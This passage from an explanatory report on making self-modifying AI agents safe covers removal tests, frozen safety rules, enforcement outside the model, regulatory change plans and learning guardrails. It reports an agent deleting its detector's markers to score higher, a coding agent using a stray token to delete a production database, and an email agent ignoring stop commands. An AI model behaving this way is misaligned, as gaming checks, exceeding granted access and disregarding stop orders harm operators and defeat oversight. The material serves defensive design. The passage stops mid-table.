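GEPA is an existing program that improves prompts by having a language model revise them. Without planting any deletions, So and colleagues ran it three times on the AppWorld agent, with task success as the only score. GEPA applied the simple gate with a batch of only four tasks, keeping a revision if it did better on them. At the end, it chose the version with the best score on 27 other tasks. Scores on those 27 tasks rose by up to 22 points, but the final versions solved 35% to 45% of fresh ordinary tasks, about the same as the original's 40%.

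All three final versions kept the credential rules word for word, but two had a new notes template with an instruction to log in with the stored details. With DeepSeek, the agent followed the rules over this instruction and caused no harm. With Qwen3-30B, the two versions misused logins in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, while the original did so in none of 80. The misuse occurred on only two and three of the 20 trap tasks, so these results show that it can happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

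A person comparing the old and new rules would have found no difference. An AI judge that looked for weakened safeguards marked every safeguard as intact in both harmful versions. It flagged 17 other revisions, but 13 of those had replaced a check with a stricter rule. Margin would not have revealed the problem either, because it counts missing safeguards and the new template was an addition.

### Freezing safety text

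One remedy is to restore the safety rules to their previous wording before testing each proposed change. The researchers did this in four of the loops where a model rewrote the text freely. The agent still improved, and the final versions solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, more than under any other gate in those loops. They misused logins in none of the trap runs with DeepSeek and in 1.9% of those with Qwen3-30B.

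In the three-step version of OpsSim, freezing only CONFIRM kept all six loops protected but lowered success by about 5 points. The other safeguards could still disappear, and the designers had to know to freeze CONFIRM. Text outside a frozen safeguard can also undermine it. One AppWorld version gained a tip that discouraged "extra profile/account checks", which PROFILE requires. In the shop, the agent could leave the email rule untouched and add a note elsewhere that regular customers dislike questions.

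The software around the agent, not its prompt, has to enforce the freeze. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) compares prohibitions in the prompt with a limit enforced when the agent tries to write a change.

### Testing with each safeguard removed

The other remedy measures margin more directly. For each proposed version, the gate removes one safeguard at a time and runs 30 trap tasks. It accepts the change only if harm stays at or below 5% after every removal. If the new version is itself protected, passing means that at least two more safeguards would have to fail before it lost that protection, so its margin is at least 2.

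Suppose the shop has only the email check and the card rule left. The gate would run the strangers' requests once without the email check and once without the card rule. If the agent proposed deleting the email check, the gate would also have to test the changed agent without the card rule, and the stranger would get the money. The gate would reject the deletion even though the agent still passed every ordinary test.

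In AppWorld, these removal tests kept all six loops protected with no loss of success on ordinary tasks. They used about as much computing as the audit with 120 extra trap tests and kept more safeguards than it did in all six matched loops, although the margin differed in only one. Four of the six loops finished with a margin of 1 instead of 2. Thirty runs are too few to be certain, so a combination with a true harm rate of 10% still passes 18% of the time.

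Removal tests can greatly reduce how much work an agent completes when the safeguards they preserve interfere with that work. In the three-step version of OpsSim, removal tests kept every loop protected by preserving three safeguards, but the final versions solved 65% of ordinary tickets, compared with 100% under the simple gate. Freezing CONFIRM gave the same protection against this one harm with a much smaller loss of performance. An operator who doesn't know which safeguard is essential may have to accept the larger loss or give the agent a fourth step.

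### A rule can remain but stop working

Removal tests check whole safeguards and can miss a change in wording. In all three freely rewritten loops that used removal tests, the agent ended up with a weaker version of VERIFY. Elsewhere, one rewrite weakened PROFILE by telling the agent to check the account only if it was unsure who owned the note, so it no longer checked when it was confidently wrong. With PROFILE as the only safeguard, harm rose from 38% with the original wording to 63% with the new wording.

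*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a related failure called "hollowing", in which work keeps its structure but loses its content, and the gate accepts it because it checks only the structure. The study recorded 14 instances. In the shop, a gate might confirm that the instructions still have a section headed "Identity checks" without testing whether the agent carries out those checks.

In *Gate Presence Is Not a Safety Invariant* (2026), Satyam Kumar, Kailash Talreja and Saurabh Jha propose "semantic floors" to address this. According to So and colleagues, these check that an edited safeguard is still present and still behaves like a reference version. The shop could keep a set of requests that the original identity check handles correctly and require the edited check to give the same answers.

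A floor can still miss lost margin if it tests the agent as a whole. In a projection by So and colleagues, a gate required only that each new version remain protected with the current model. The agent would always meet that requirement, but its margin would settle at 1, and after 64 rounds a switch to Qwen3-30B would lead to misuse in about 34% of trap runs. Testing each edited safeguard alone, as the researchers did with PROFILE, exposes weaknesses that are hidden when the other safeguards still protect the agent.

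### Repeating the tests after a model change

Margin depends on both the harness and the model. The original AppWorld harness has a margin of 2 with DeepSeek but only 1 with Qwen3-30B, because removing AUTH alone leaves that model unprotected. An operator who changes the model therefore needs to repeat the removal tests, even if the instructions haven't changed. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a similar routine for new capabilities, in which developers rerun their existing safety checks at every release.

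If the operator already knows which cheaper model might take over, the gate can run its removal tests with that model from the start. When the researchers did this with Qwen3-30B, the gate accepted no deletions, and the final versions misused no logins with either model. For a harness with four safeguards, testing the full set and each removal takes 5 × 30 = 150 trap runs per model. The shop could do these runs while the old model is still handling refunds.

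## Which safeguards should the agent be unable to change?

Acceptance gates, removal tests and frozen safety rules work only if the agent can't edit them or the records they depend on. Designers can easily overlook those records. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The system tests each new version on programming problems and keeps working versions in an archive, so that later ones can build on any of them. In the main experiment, it raised its success rate on SWE-bench, a standard set of such problems, from 20% to 50% in 80 rounds.

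In a smaller experiment, the researchers had the system work on a fault in its underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the agent's program added special markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the tool call was fake.

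Each version ran three problems and could score up to 2.0. One version reached 1.67 through real improvements. Another scored 2.0 after only two changes, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls without the detector finding any markers. A gate that kept the highest score would have selected the second version over the first.

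The researchers had already hidden the detector's code from the agent because they saw more of these shortcuts when the agent could read it, though they give no rates. Hiding the detector wasn't enough, because the markers it looked for came from code that the agent could edit. This is one case from one run, so it can't show how often such changes happen. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in an isolated sandbox with strict time limits and recorded every code change. They suggest that future systems might have an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

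### A permission that was too broad

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and a company called Railway hosted the database. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* repeats the account that the founder, Jer Crane, gave on social media. The agent was doing a routine task when its credentials failed to match. It then found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

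Crane had created the token to manage web domains, and he says Railway never warned him that it could also delete data. In Railway's account, Abdelwahab adds that customers could undo a deletion made through the company's website for 48 hours, while one made through its programming interface took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee described the same gap in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026). Railway later recovered PocketOS's data and, as Tom's Hardware reported, extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface.

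A token limited to domains would have prevented the deletion, and a delay or a separate backup would have made it easy to reverse. Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both prohibited destructive actions, but Crane told readers that both failed at once, according to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*. Two rules that rely on the same model following its instructions give less protection than two independent safeguards would. The agent's widely quoted "confession" adds little, because a model's later explanation of why it acted is not reliable.

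### An instruction that dropped out of memory

Two months earlier, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, had connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's earlier conversation to make room, and Yue says this removed her instruction. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she sent three messages telling the agent to stop. It carried on, so she ran to the computer to end it.

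The reports disagree about the damage. Goldman (2026) writes in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails. All the reports rely on Yue's posts, and she was not certain of the cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had tried to remove other instructions that told the agent to be proactive and wondered whether she had missed one.

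Neither agent was self-optimising by Wei and colleagues' definition. But an agent that rewrites its instructions every night has many more chances to lose one. If the email service had required Yue's approval for every deletion, the missing instruction would have mattered much less.

### Enforcement outside the model

Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the checker and may skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing the checker. Only enforced compliance gives a guarantee. In the refund shop, the agent would send each proposed refund to a separate program, which would check it and, if it passed, pay it using a credential that the agent never holds. The credential should be scoped to named actions. For example, it might allow refunds on existing orders but no price changes, and expire after an hour.

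Spending and rate limits restrict the damage from decisions that the checker gets wrong. If the payment service allows at most 60 refunds an hour of up to $100 each, and a supervisor needs half an hour to respond to an alarm, the agent can pay out at most

$$60 \times \$100 \times 0.5 = \$3{,}000$$

in the meantime. A rate limit would not have helped PocketOS, where a single call did all the damage. Irreversible actions need a delay instead, so the shop might hold larger refunds for an hour before the money leaves.

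The log, the test cases and the scoring program also belong outside the agent. If the checker writes the log, the agent can't stop recording its tool use the way the coding agent did. Each log entry can include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so that if anyone alters an old entry, the hash in the next one no longer matches.

Kaptein and colleagues propose a similar fingerprint for the agent. The checker stores a hash of the agent's definition when the organisation registers it, recomputes the hash before each task, and blocks the task if the two hashes differ. The organisation would have to re-register a self-optimising agent after every accepted self-change. The shop could then be sure it was running a version the gate had approved, provided the hash covers everything the agent can alter. If the hash covers the instructions but not the notes, the check will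 miss a harmful note.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a separate control layer for robots in simulation. Across 1,000 randomised trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, unsafe execution continued in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer. Simpler filters that checked actions only before execution stopped unauthorised actions equally well, but they detected none of the violations that arose during execution, while the full layer detected 61.3%. Sending every action through a checker therefore doesn't ensure that the checker judges each one correctly. Kaptein and colleagues assume that every action goes through the checker, but they leave open how far this holds for agents that write and run code.

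### Rules about sequences of actions

To catch harm that only a sequence of steps reveals, Kaptein and colleagues write a rule as a function

$$\pi(A, P, s^*, \Sigma) \in [0, 1]$$

where $A$ is the agent's identity, $P$ is the path of steps it has taken in this task, $s^*$ is the action it proposes, and $\Sigma$ is information shared across all the organisation's agents. The result is meant to be the probability that the action breaks the rule. Ordinary permissions are a special case that ignores $P$ and $\Sigma$.

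Their rule against leaking data gives each source a sensitivity level. If $s^*$ sends data outside the organisation, the rule returns

$$\pi = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the highest level the agent has read so far and $\sigma_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the highest level possible. For any other action it returns zero.

Suppose the shop rates an order record 1 and a customer's identity document 3, with a ceiling of 4. The agent wants to email a courier about a lost parcel. If it has read only the order, the rule returns 0.25. If it has also opened the identity document, the same email gets 0.75. A second rule limits the length of a task and returns 0.2 at the 20th of 100 permitted steps. The checker combines the two as the chance of breaking at least one rule:

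$$v = 1 - (1 - 0.75)(1 - 0.2) = 0.80$$

Without the identity document, the total would be 0.40. If the shop sends every score above 0.5 to a supervisor, only the email that follows the identity document needs approval. The checker can keep the highest sensitivity level and the number of steps instead of rereading the whole path each time.

These scores are less precise than they look, because the 0.75 comes from levels that somebody chose and the formula treats the rules as independent. Kaptein and colleagues list calibration as an open problem and report no experiments. The rule also applies regardless of the email's content, so a harmless question to the courier would go to the supervisor, just as a real leak would.

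The shared information $\Sigma$ matters because each customer's conversation is a separate path. A rule that counts refunds to the same card over 30 days would catch a series of small unjustified refunds to a few people, but would miss them if each went to a different customer.

### Switching to a trusted fallback

A checker usually blocks an action it finds dangerous, but blocking can also be dangerous because the system may still need to act, as when a car is heading for an obstacle. Control engineers handle this with runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a complex controller that is not fully verified and switches to a simpler, trusted one when necessary. Qin and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture. Runtime assurance suits an agent that changes itself because safety depends on the monitor and the fallback controller, which engineers can keep fixed while the main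 controller changes.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs $10^2/(2 \times 5) = 10$ metres to stop, so a monitor that applies the brakes 8 metres from a wall acts too late.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply this idea to language-model agents. Let $\ell(s_t)$ measure how far the situation at time $t$ is from failure, with negative values meaning that failure has happened. The value of the agent's current situation $z$ is

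$$V(z) = \max_{b}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

where $b$ ranges over all the ways the agent could behave from now on. The formula takes the closest approach to failure under each behaviour and picks the behaviour that stays furthest away. If $V$ is negative, nothing the agent does can prevent failure. The guardrail therefore lets a proposed action through only if it predicts that recovery will still be possible afterwards. Otherwise it substitutes the fallback's action.

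One of their shopping tests shows why this differs from judging one step at a time. A cart held seven items worth $469.89, and the agent could remove five of them to get within a $50 budget. An unprotected Llama agent first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. The two cheapest items left cost $34.00 and $16.99, or $50.99 together, so the agent could no longer meet the budget after its third removal. It finished at $118.98. With the researchers' guardrail, ReGuard, the agent finished at $40.94. Across eight starting carts, ReGuard kept seven within budget, as did GPT-4o without special training, while the unprotected Llama models kept four or five within budget.

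In a driving simulation, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs when it did all the steering, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85.2% for a controller with exact knowledge of the simulated world. When ReGuard instead protected three other Llama agents, stepping in only when needed, it produced the highest success rate for all three. A checker that could only block actions had fewer crashes because blocking ended the simulation, but no more cars reached the goal. Adding a separately trained fallback barely helped, because the checker looked only one step ahead and detected danger too late.

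ReGuard can also guide a person. In a third simulation, it gave written advice to a driver played by another model, and the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. The success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6% for a driver who responded only to urgent warnings. The researchers supplied the correct steering action, so this experiment tested only how well ReGuard could phrase the advice.

ReGuard's main weakness was overconfidence, as it recognised only 56% of the actions from which its fallback failed to recover. It also needs a simulator that predicts consequences reliably, and it protects against only the failure that its designers specified. The same guardrail worked with three models without retraining, which is encouraging for agents that change, but Pandya and colleagues did not test it on an agent that changes itself. The shop wouldn't need anything so elaborate for most refunds,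 because telling the customer that a person will decide is already a safe fallback.

### What a machine can check about the boundary

Engineers can prove some properties of a boundary even when they can't prove much about the agent inside it. In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Deepak Soni describes software in which each action needs its own single-use token, which a control program issues only after an "allow" verdict. Soni built a small model of this process and used a computer to examine every state the model could reach.

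| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No action runs without a valid token | Held in all 291 states of the model | Whether the verdict was right |
| The agent can't edit the rules for accepting its changes | Held for all 72 inputs to a model of the gate | Whether the full program matches the model |
| Instructions planted by attackers cause no real action | 432 of 432 test attacks blocked | Other attacks |
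| The gate accepts real gains and rejects false ones | One small model's accuracy rose from 20% to 70%, and the gate rejected a change that only raised its confidence | Other models and tasks |

Soni also built deliberately faulty models to confirm that the checker could detect errors, and it caught every one. To keep the model in line with the software, he replays records of real runs through it. However, the model leaves out the component that scores an action's risk, which was learned from data. In the shop, such a proof would ensure that no refund went out without an "allow" verdict, but the verdict could still be wrong. The paper describes six core rules as holding through every release, but the exhaustive check covers only three of them. All the results come from Soni's own tests, as he acknowledges.

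In Soni's first version of self-improvement, the agent can propose changes to policy rules, such as thresholds and blocked categories, but has no way to propose changes to the tests or the checker. A change that makes a rule stricter can take effect automatically once it passes the tests, but a person must approve any change that loosens one. In a demonstration, the system lowered the risk score that triggers a notification from 0.80 to 0.59. Without human approval, such a system can only make its rules stricter, which means more interruptions for staff and, as the driving experiments show, isn't always safer.

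### Do fixed rules block too much and miss new harms?

Fixed rules cover only the harms that somebody thought of, and they can block useful actions that nobody foresaw. Kaptein and colleagues also warn that a restriction may push an agent onto a path its designers never considered. The PocketOS agent looked for another token after its credentials failed to match. Zhang and colleagues gave their agent no control over the process that chose which versions to develop, and they think this may have limited how fast the system could improve.

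The agent must be unable to change the rules, but people can still change them. When the shop's staff discover a new kind of fraud, they can add a rule that afternoon. Limits on outcomes also cover some harms that nobody listed, since a daily cap on refunds applies whatever the reason for them. Fixed safeguards need not slow the agent's improvement much either. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score with its selection process fixed, although the researchers fixed it to save computing rather than for safety.

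Blocking too much is harder to avoid. Kaptein and colleagues define the aim as completing as much useful work as possible while keeping expected violations below a set limit. If a checker blocks everything, the agent stays within the limit but completes no work. The shop should count the justified refunds that its rules delay as well as the unjustified ones they stop. If a rule delays 50 honest customers a day to prevent one bad refund of $20, staff should probably narrow it.

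Payment limits don't prevent rude replies or leaked addresses, and staff can't write a rule against a new harm until they notice it. A guardrail that learns might react sooner. The agent also needs some freedom to change itself within set limits, or it can't improve. The shop could let it reword its greetings or change the order in which it looks up records, while preventing it from changing the payment limits, the tests or the log.

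## Which changes can be approved in advance?

Most changes that would improve the refund agent are riskier than a new greeting but less risky than a higher payment limit. If staff reviewed every one, they would have a proposal to read each morning. A middle course between reviewing them all and forbidding them all is to agree in advance which changes the agent may make, how to test them, and when a change must go back to a person. American regulators already let medical device makers work this way, and the EU's AI Act contains a similar rule.

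### The FDA's change control plan

A company that significantly changes a medical device usually has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before selling the new version. For AI software that its maker keeps retraining, this could mean a long series of applications. Since December 2022, US law has let companies submit a predetermined change control plan with an application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the listed changes without applying again. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for three parts, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise:

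- The description of modifications lists specific changes that the company can verify. It states how often they may happen, whether software makes them automatically, and whether every device gets the same change.
- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the results that a new version must achieve and the conditions for a rollback.
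- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.

One example in the guidance is intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan allows this if the new version's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original's. The guidance doesn't specify the numbers. If, for example, the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is two points, the maker must show statistically that the new version detects more than 88%.

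Comparing each version with the original device limits the total loss in performance. If each version only had to stay within two points of the previous one, ten updates could each lose 1.5 points and pass, and the last version would detect 75% of emergencies. The 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance, which has the same three parts, recommends testing each new version against both the original and the previous one.

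In the same example, retraining also lets the software predict instability before it begins. The company needs a new application to advertise this, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. A listed change can also need a new application if the company can't follow the protocol, for instance because it had to use a different method to establish the right answers. If a new version misses its target and the company can't resolve the failure, it records the failure and doesn't release the change. Changing the plan generally requires a new application too. Likewise, a self-optimising agent must not be able to add to its own list of pre-approved changes.

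There is little experience of how well such plans work, and the FDA's examples are hypothetical. Most makers of AI devices did not use one between 2023 and 2025, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, which reports on research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the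 technical documentation.

The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of what may require a new assessment. Retraining that the provider described in advance would probably be exempt. A tool that an agent builds for itself is harder to classify, because it might count as new architecture.

Even with a list of approved changes, developers of systems that keep learning must also meet Article 15 of the Act, which requires them to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The refund agent's overly generous refunds could influence its later inputs in this way.

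The Act requires a detailed description of the planned changes but does not specify how narrow they must be. A provider might write that an agent "may revise its instructions to improve service", which nobody could test in advance. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself, so an outside reviewer might not see that sentence beforehand. For medical devices that keep learning, Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the Act's assessment fits with the one under medical-device law.

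The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 delayed them until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already cover, and until 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but the shop could still use the method.

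### Official guidance on agents

A company could apply the approval checkpoints in Singapore's framework to new refund rules. In the United States, the standards agency NIST began an initiative on agents in early 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists its three pillars as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. None specifically addresses controlling changes to agents after release. The identity research comes closest, because a permission granted to "the refund agent" should specify which version may use it.

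An article on self-improving AI in the National Law Review goes further, suggesting that firms classify systems by how independently they operate and require documented human approval before a model modifies itself. That rule would make sense for a system that retrains its own model, but applying it to every edit of a refund agent's notes would bring back the daily pile of proposals.

### Permissions that widen with a good record

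Graded autonomy means giving an agent more freedom as it builds a record of good performance and taking some back after a failure. The shop might use three levels. At the lowest, the agent only drafts decisions for staff to approve. At the next, it pays refunds of up to $25, and at the highest, up to $100.

To build the record, staff check 50 randomly chosen decisions a day. If $n$ checked decisions contain no mistakes, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below the $p$ that solves

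$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After six days and 300 decisions without a mistake, the upper limit on the agent's error rate is about 1%, and the shop might raise the agent's level. But an agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 checks without a mistake. A shop that insists on a perfect record will hold back many good agents, so it might accept one or two small errors and check more decisions. After a serious failure, such as paying a stranger, the shop should lower the agent's level at once.

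Good decisions on $25 refunds are also weak evidence of how the agent would handle $100 refunds, which may attract different claims. Before raising the level, the shop could have the agent draft decisions on larger refunds while staff still make the final ones. The FDA is considering a similar progression for medical devices that use generative AI, inspired by how physicians train and earn credentials. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the evidence could range from tests on past patient data, through "shadow deployment", in which the device runs without affecting care, to a prospective study.

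### Does a record still count after a self-change?

An agent's track record applies only to the version that produced it. One new instruction can change hundreds of the agent's decisions the next day, which is a reason to treat it differently from an employee, who keeps the same responsibilities while learning. In Shao and colleagues' simulation, the agent's behaviour collapsed after sixty good rounds. A good record can also add to the over-trust that IMDA warns of, according to Fintech News Singapore.

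The strictest answer is to start a new record after every self-change. But if the agent changes every night, staff never check more than 50 decisions by the same version. Even if all 50 are correct, they can only show that the error rate is below about 6%, so the agent would never leave the lowest level.

A better answer is to measure how much the change altered. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ be the error rates of the two versions, and let $d$ be the share of requests on which they decide differently. Whenever the new version is wrong, either the old one was wrong too or the two disagreed, so

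$$e_{\text{new}} \le e_{\text{old}} + d.$$

Suppose the old version's record shows an error rate below 1%, and the two versions disagree on 12 of 1,000 recent requests. Allowing for chance, $d$ is probably below 1.9%, so the new version's error rate is probably below 2.9%. Staff can tighten that estimate by reading the 12 cases, since the new version may be right in most of them.

The shop should compare each new version with the version that the record is based on. If it compared each version only with the previous night's, ten changes of 1.2% each could together produce disagreement on 12% of requests. A low $d$ can also hide a rare but serious failure. If one request in 5,000 comes from a stranger using somebody else's order number, an agent that starts paying all such requests adds only 0.02 percentage points to $d$, so the shop still needs removal tests for its safeguards.

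### A change plan for the refund agent

The plan below combines advance approval with graded autonomy.

| | Free | Tested | Needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Which of 20 greetings written by staff it uses; the order in which it opens records | How it reads couriers' tracking codes; how it words questions about damaged goods | Who gets a refund; what counts as proof; identity checks; new tools; anything not listed |
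| Before use | The system logs the change | The system tests the day's changes together each night | The supervisor reads the proposal and the test results, then approves or refuses it |
| Effect on the agent's record | None | The record carries over, with $d$ added to the error rate | The agent returns to drafting decisions and starts a new record |
| What moves a change to a stricter class | A complaint that staff trace to it | A failed test, or different decisions on more than 2% of requests | Not applicable |

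The nightly test uses 2,000 past requests for which staff have recorded the right decision. The new version must pass the removal tests, and the share of requests on which it pays an unjustified refund may be at most one percentage point higher than the original agent's. Only staff can change the payment limits, the tests, the log and the plan itself, so none of the classes includes them.

A program outside the agent sorts the changes, because an agent that sorted its own could label a change to its refund rules as a change to its greeting. The program sorts each change by which stored setting or file it alters. The agent therefore chooses from prepared greetings, since one it wrote itself could promise every customer a refund and still be sorted as a greeting change.

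The early-refund instruction would go straight to the supervisor because it concerns who gets a refund. A less obvious case is a note that gives the wrong meaning for a tracking code, such as "lost" instead of "delayed". It would enter the tested class, but if it led the agent to refund many delayed parcels, the 2% limit would send it to the supervisor.

### Where the medical model fits badly

A device maker can spend months collecting data for one update. If the refund agent changed every hour, it would handle only about 42 requests between changes, too few to show much about any version. Testing the day's changes together each night avoids this problem and also reveals some harmful combinations. If the test fails, the system can retest half of the changes at a time to look for the cause. Nightly testing slows learning, because an agent that discovers a courier strike at nine in the morning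 can't use a tested change until the next day. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates, and suggests that companies limit the range of those updates.

A plan also saves little work if most proposals are of kinds it doesn't list. Sending these to a person is safe if that person has time to read them. If the supervisor keeps approving the same kind of change, staff can define it narrowly and move it to the tested class. If the proposals have nothing in common, the shop may have to limit how many the agent can make.

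Regulators are facing this problem with medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, according to an FDA discussion paper of August 2026, these devices could change through their underlying model, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails and orchestration logic. A self-optimising agent can alter many of the same parts. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards, though the discussion paper sets no policy. This approach seems reasonable for small refunds, because the shop can afford a few mistakes while it corrects the agent. It suits customers' addresses less well, because a leak can't be undone once monitoring detects it.

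Some changes don't come from the agent. The National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that many medical products rely on AI from another company, which may update it after the device's release. The refund agent's model could likewise be replaced without the agent having proposed anything. The shop should ask its supplier to keep the model version fixed, and treat any new version as a change that needs a person's approval.

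## How can a guardrail learn while the agent is in use?

The refund shop's change plan limits how the agent may change, but customers can invent a new fraud at any time. Suppose a customer claims that a $60 vase arrived broken and sends a photograph, and the agent pays the refund. A week later, another customer reports that the photograph is hers, copied from a review she posted on the shop's website. None of the shop's rules covers copied photographs because nobody had thought of them.

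A guardrail that learns would draft rules that staff could otherwise write by hand, and nobody would have to retrain a model. Researchers have built several such guardrails since 2025. They differ mainly in the kind of rule they write and in how much evidence a rule needs before it affects decisions. In the shop, they would all still work within fixed limits, such as the $100 cap on refunds.

### AGrail writes its own checks

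Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AGrail*, describe an early design that keeps a memory of safety checks. A check is a short written test, such as making sure that a file move won't overwrite another file. AGrail uses two copies of the same language model, the Analyzer and the Executor. When the agent proposes an action, the guardrail goes through four steps:

1. It looks in its memory for similar actions and retrieves the checks stored with them.
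2. The Analyzer revises these checks, merges duplicates and adds new ones. It works from general aims, such as keeping information confidential, and from any requirements that staff have written.
3. The Executor deletes checks that are redundant, wrong or likely to block legitimate actions. It carries out the rest by reasoning or by running a tool, such as a program that inspects the computer's files.
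4. The guardrail allows or blocks the action and stores the surviving checks for next time.

AGrail gets no outside feedback on whether its decision was right. It learns from its own models' judgement, so the customer's report about the vase would reach it only if staff turned the report into a written requirement.

Luo and colleagues tested AGrail on agents that operate a computer. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its model, AGrail let through 95.6% of harmless actions. It stopped every attack that used planted instructions and all but 5% of attacks whose danger depended on the state of the computer. The same Claude model, asked directly whether each action was safe, let through only 50% of harmless actions. LLaMA Guard 3, a model trained to classify harmful content, let through all the harmless actions but stopped no attacks of either kind.

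Memory accounts for only part of that performance. In a separate test on web tasks, AGrail with Claude was 95.6% accurate without memory and 99.1% accurate with a memory that it kept updating. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 84.1%, but it varied more when the researchers shuffled the cases, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points compared with 1.2 for Claude. A shop can't choose the order in which frauds arrive, so it would need a strong model for this design.

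### LiSA waits for several reports

Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, start from users' reports of wrong decisions. The model that judges the agent's actions stays fixed, and only the rules in its prompt change. At the end of each day, LiSA updates those rules:

1. A stronger language model turns the day's reports into at most three broad rules. Each rule recommends allowing or refusing some kind of action.
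2. A program groups broad rules with similar meanings, keeps one wording from each group and adds up the evidence for them.
3. The program also looks for similar cases with opposite correct decisions. For these it writes narrower local rules, which state what distinguishes the cases to allow from the cases to refuse.

When a new action arrives, LiSA retrieves up to two broad and two local rules that seem relevant. The model reads them and decides. If no rule qualifies, the original guardrail decides as it did before.

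LiSA is conservative because a broad rule can't influence decisions until enough evidence supports it. Let $s$ be the number of cases that support a rule and $c$ the number that contradict it. LiSA starts by treating every possible accuracy for the rule as equally likely. After the evidence comes in, the accuracy follows a $\mathrm{Beta}(1+s,\,1+c)$ distribution, and LiSA takes the value that the accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. For a rule without contradictions, this value is

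$$\mathrm{Conf} = 0.05^{1/(s+1)}.$$

A rule with one supporting report has a confidence of only 0.22, even if nothing contradicts it. Confidence rises to 0.549 with four reports and 0.607 with five. The threshold is 0.55, so a rule needs five reports if there are no contradictions, seven if there is one and nine if there are two.

The vase report would therefore produce a rule such as "Refuse damage claims supported by someone else's photograph", but the rule would have to wait until it had enough evidence to meet the threshold. Suppose the shop's guardrail then refuses an honest customer because her photograph also appears in a review she wrote. If she reports the mistake, LiSA has two similar cases with opposite answers. It can write one local rule for refusing copied photographs and another for accepting the customer's own. Local rules don't have to meet the threshold, though the model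 is given the amount of evidence for each one.

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use with benchmarks on privacy and harmful agent behaviour. They measured performance with an F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of refusals that were correct, with recall $R$, the share of harmful actions that the guardrail refused:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They calculated the same score for decisions to allow an action and averaged the two scores, so a guardrail can't score well by refusing everything. They also reversed some of the reported answers to simulate user mistakes.

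| Guardrail | All reports correct | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
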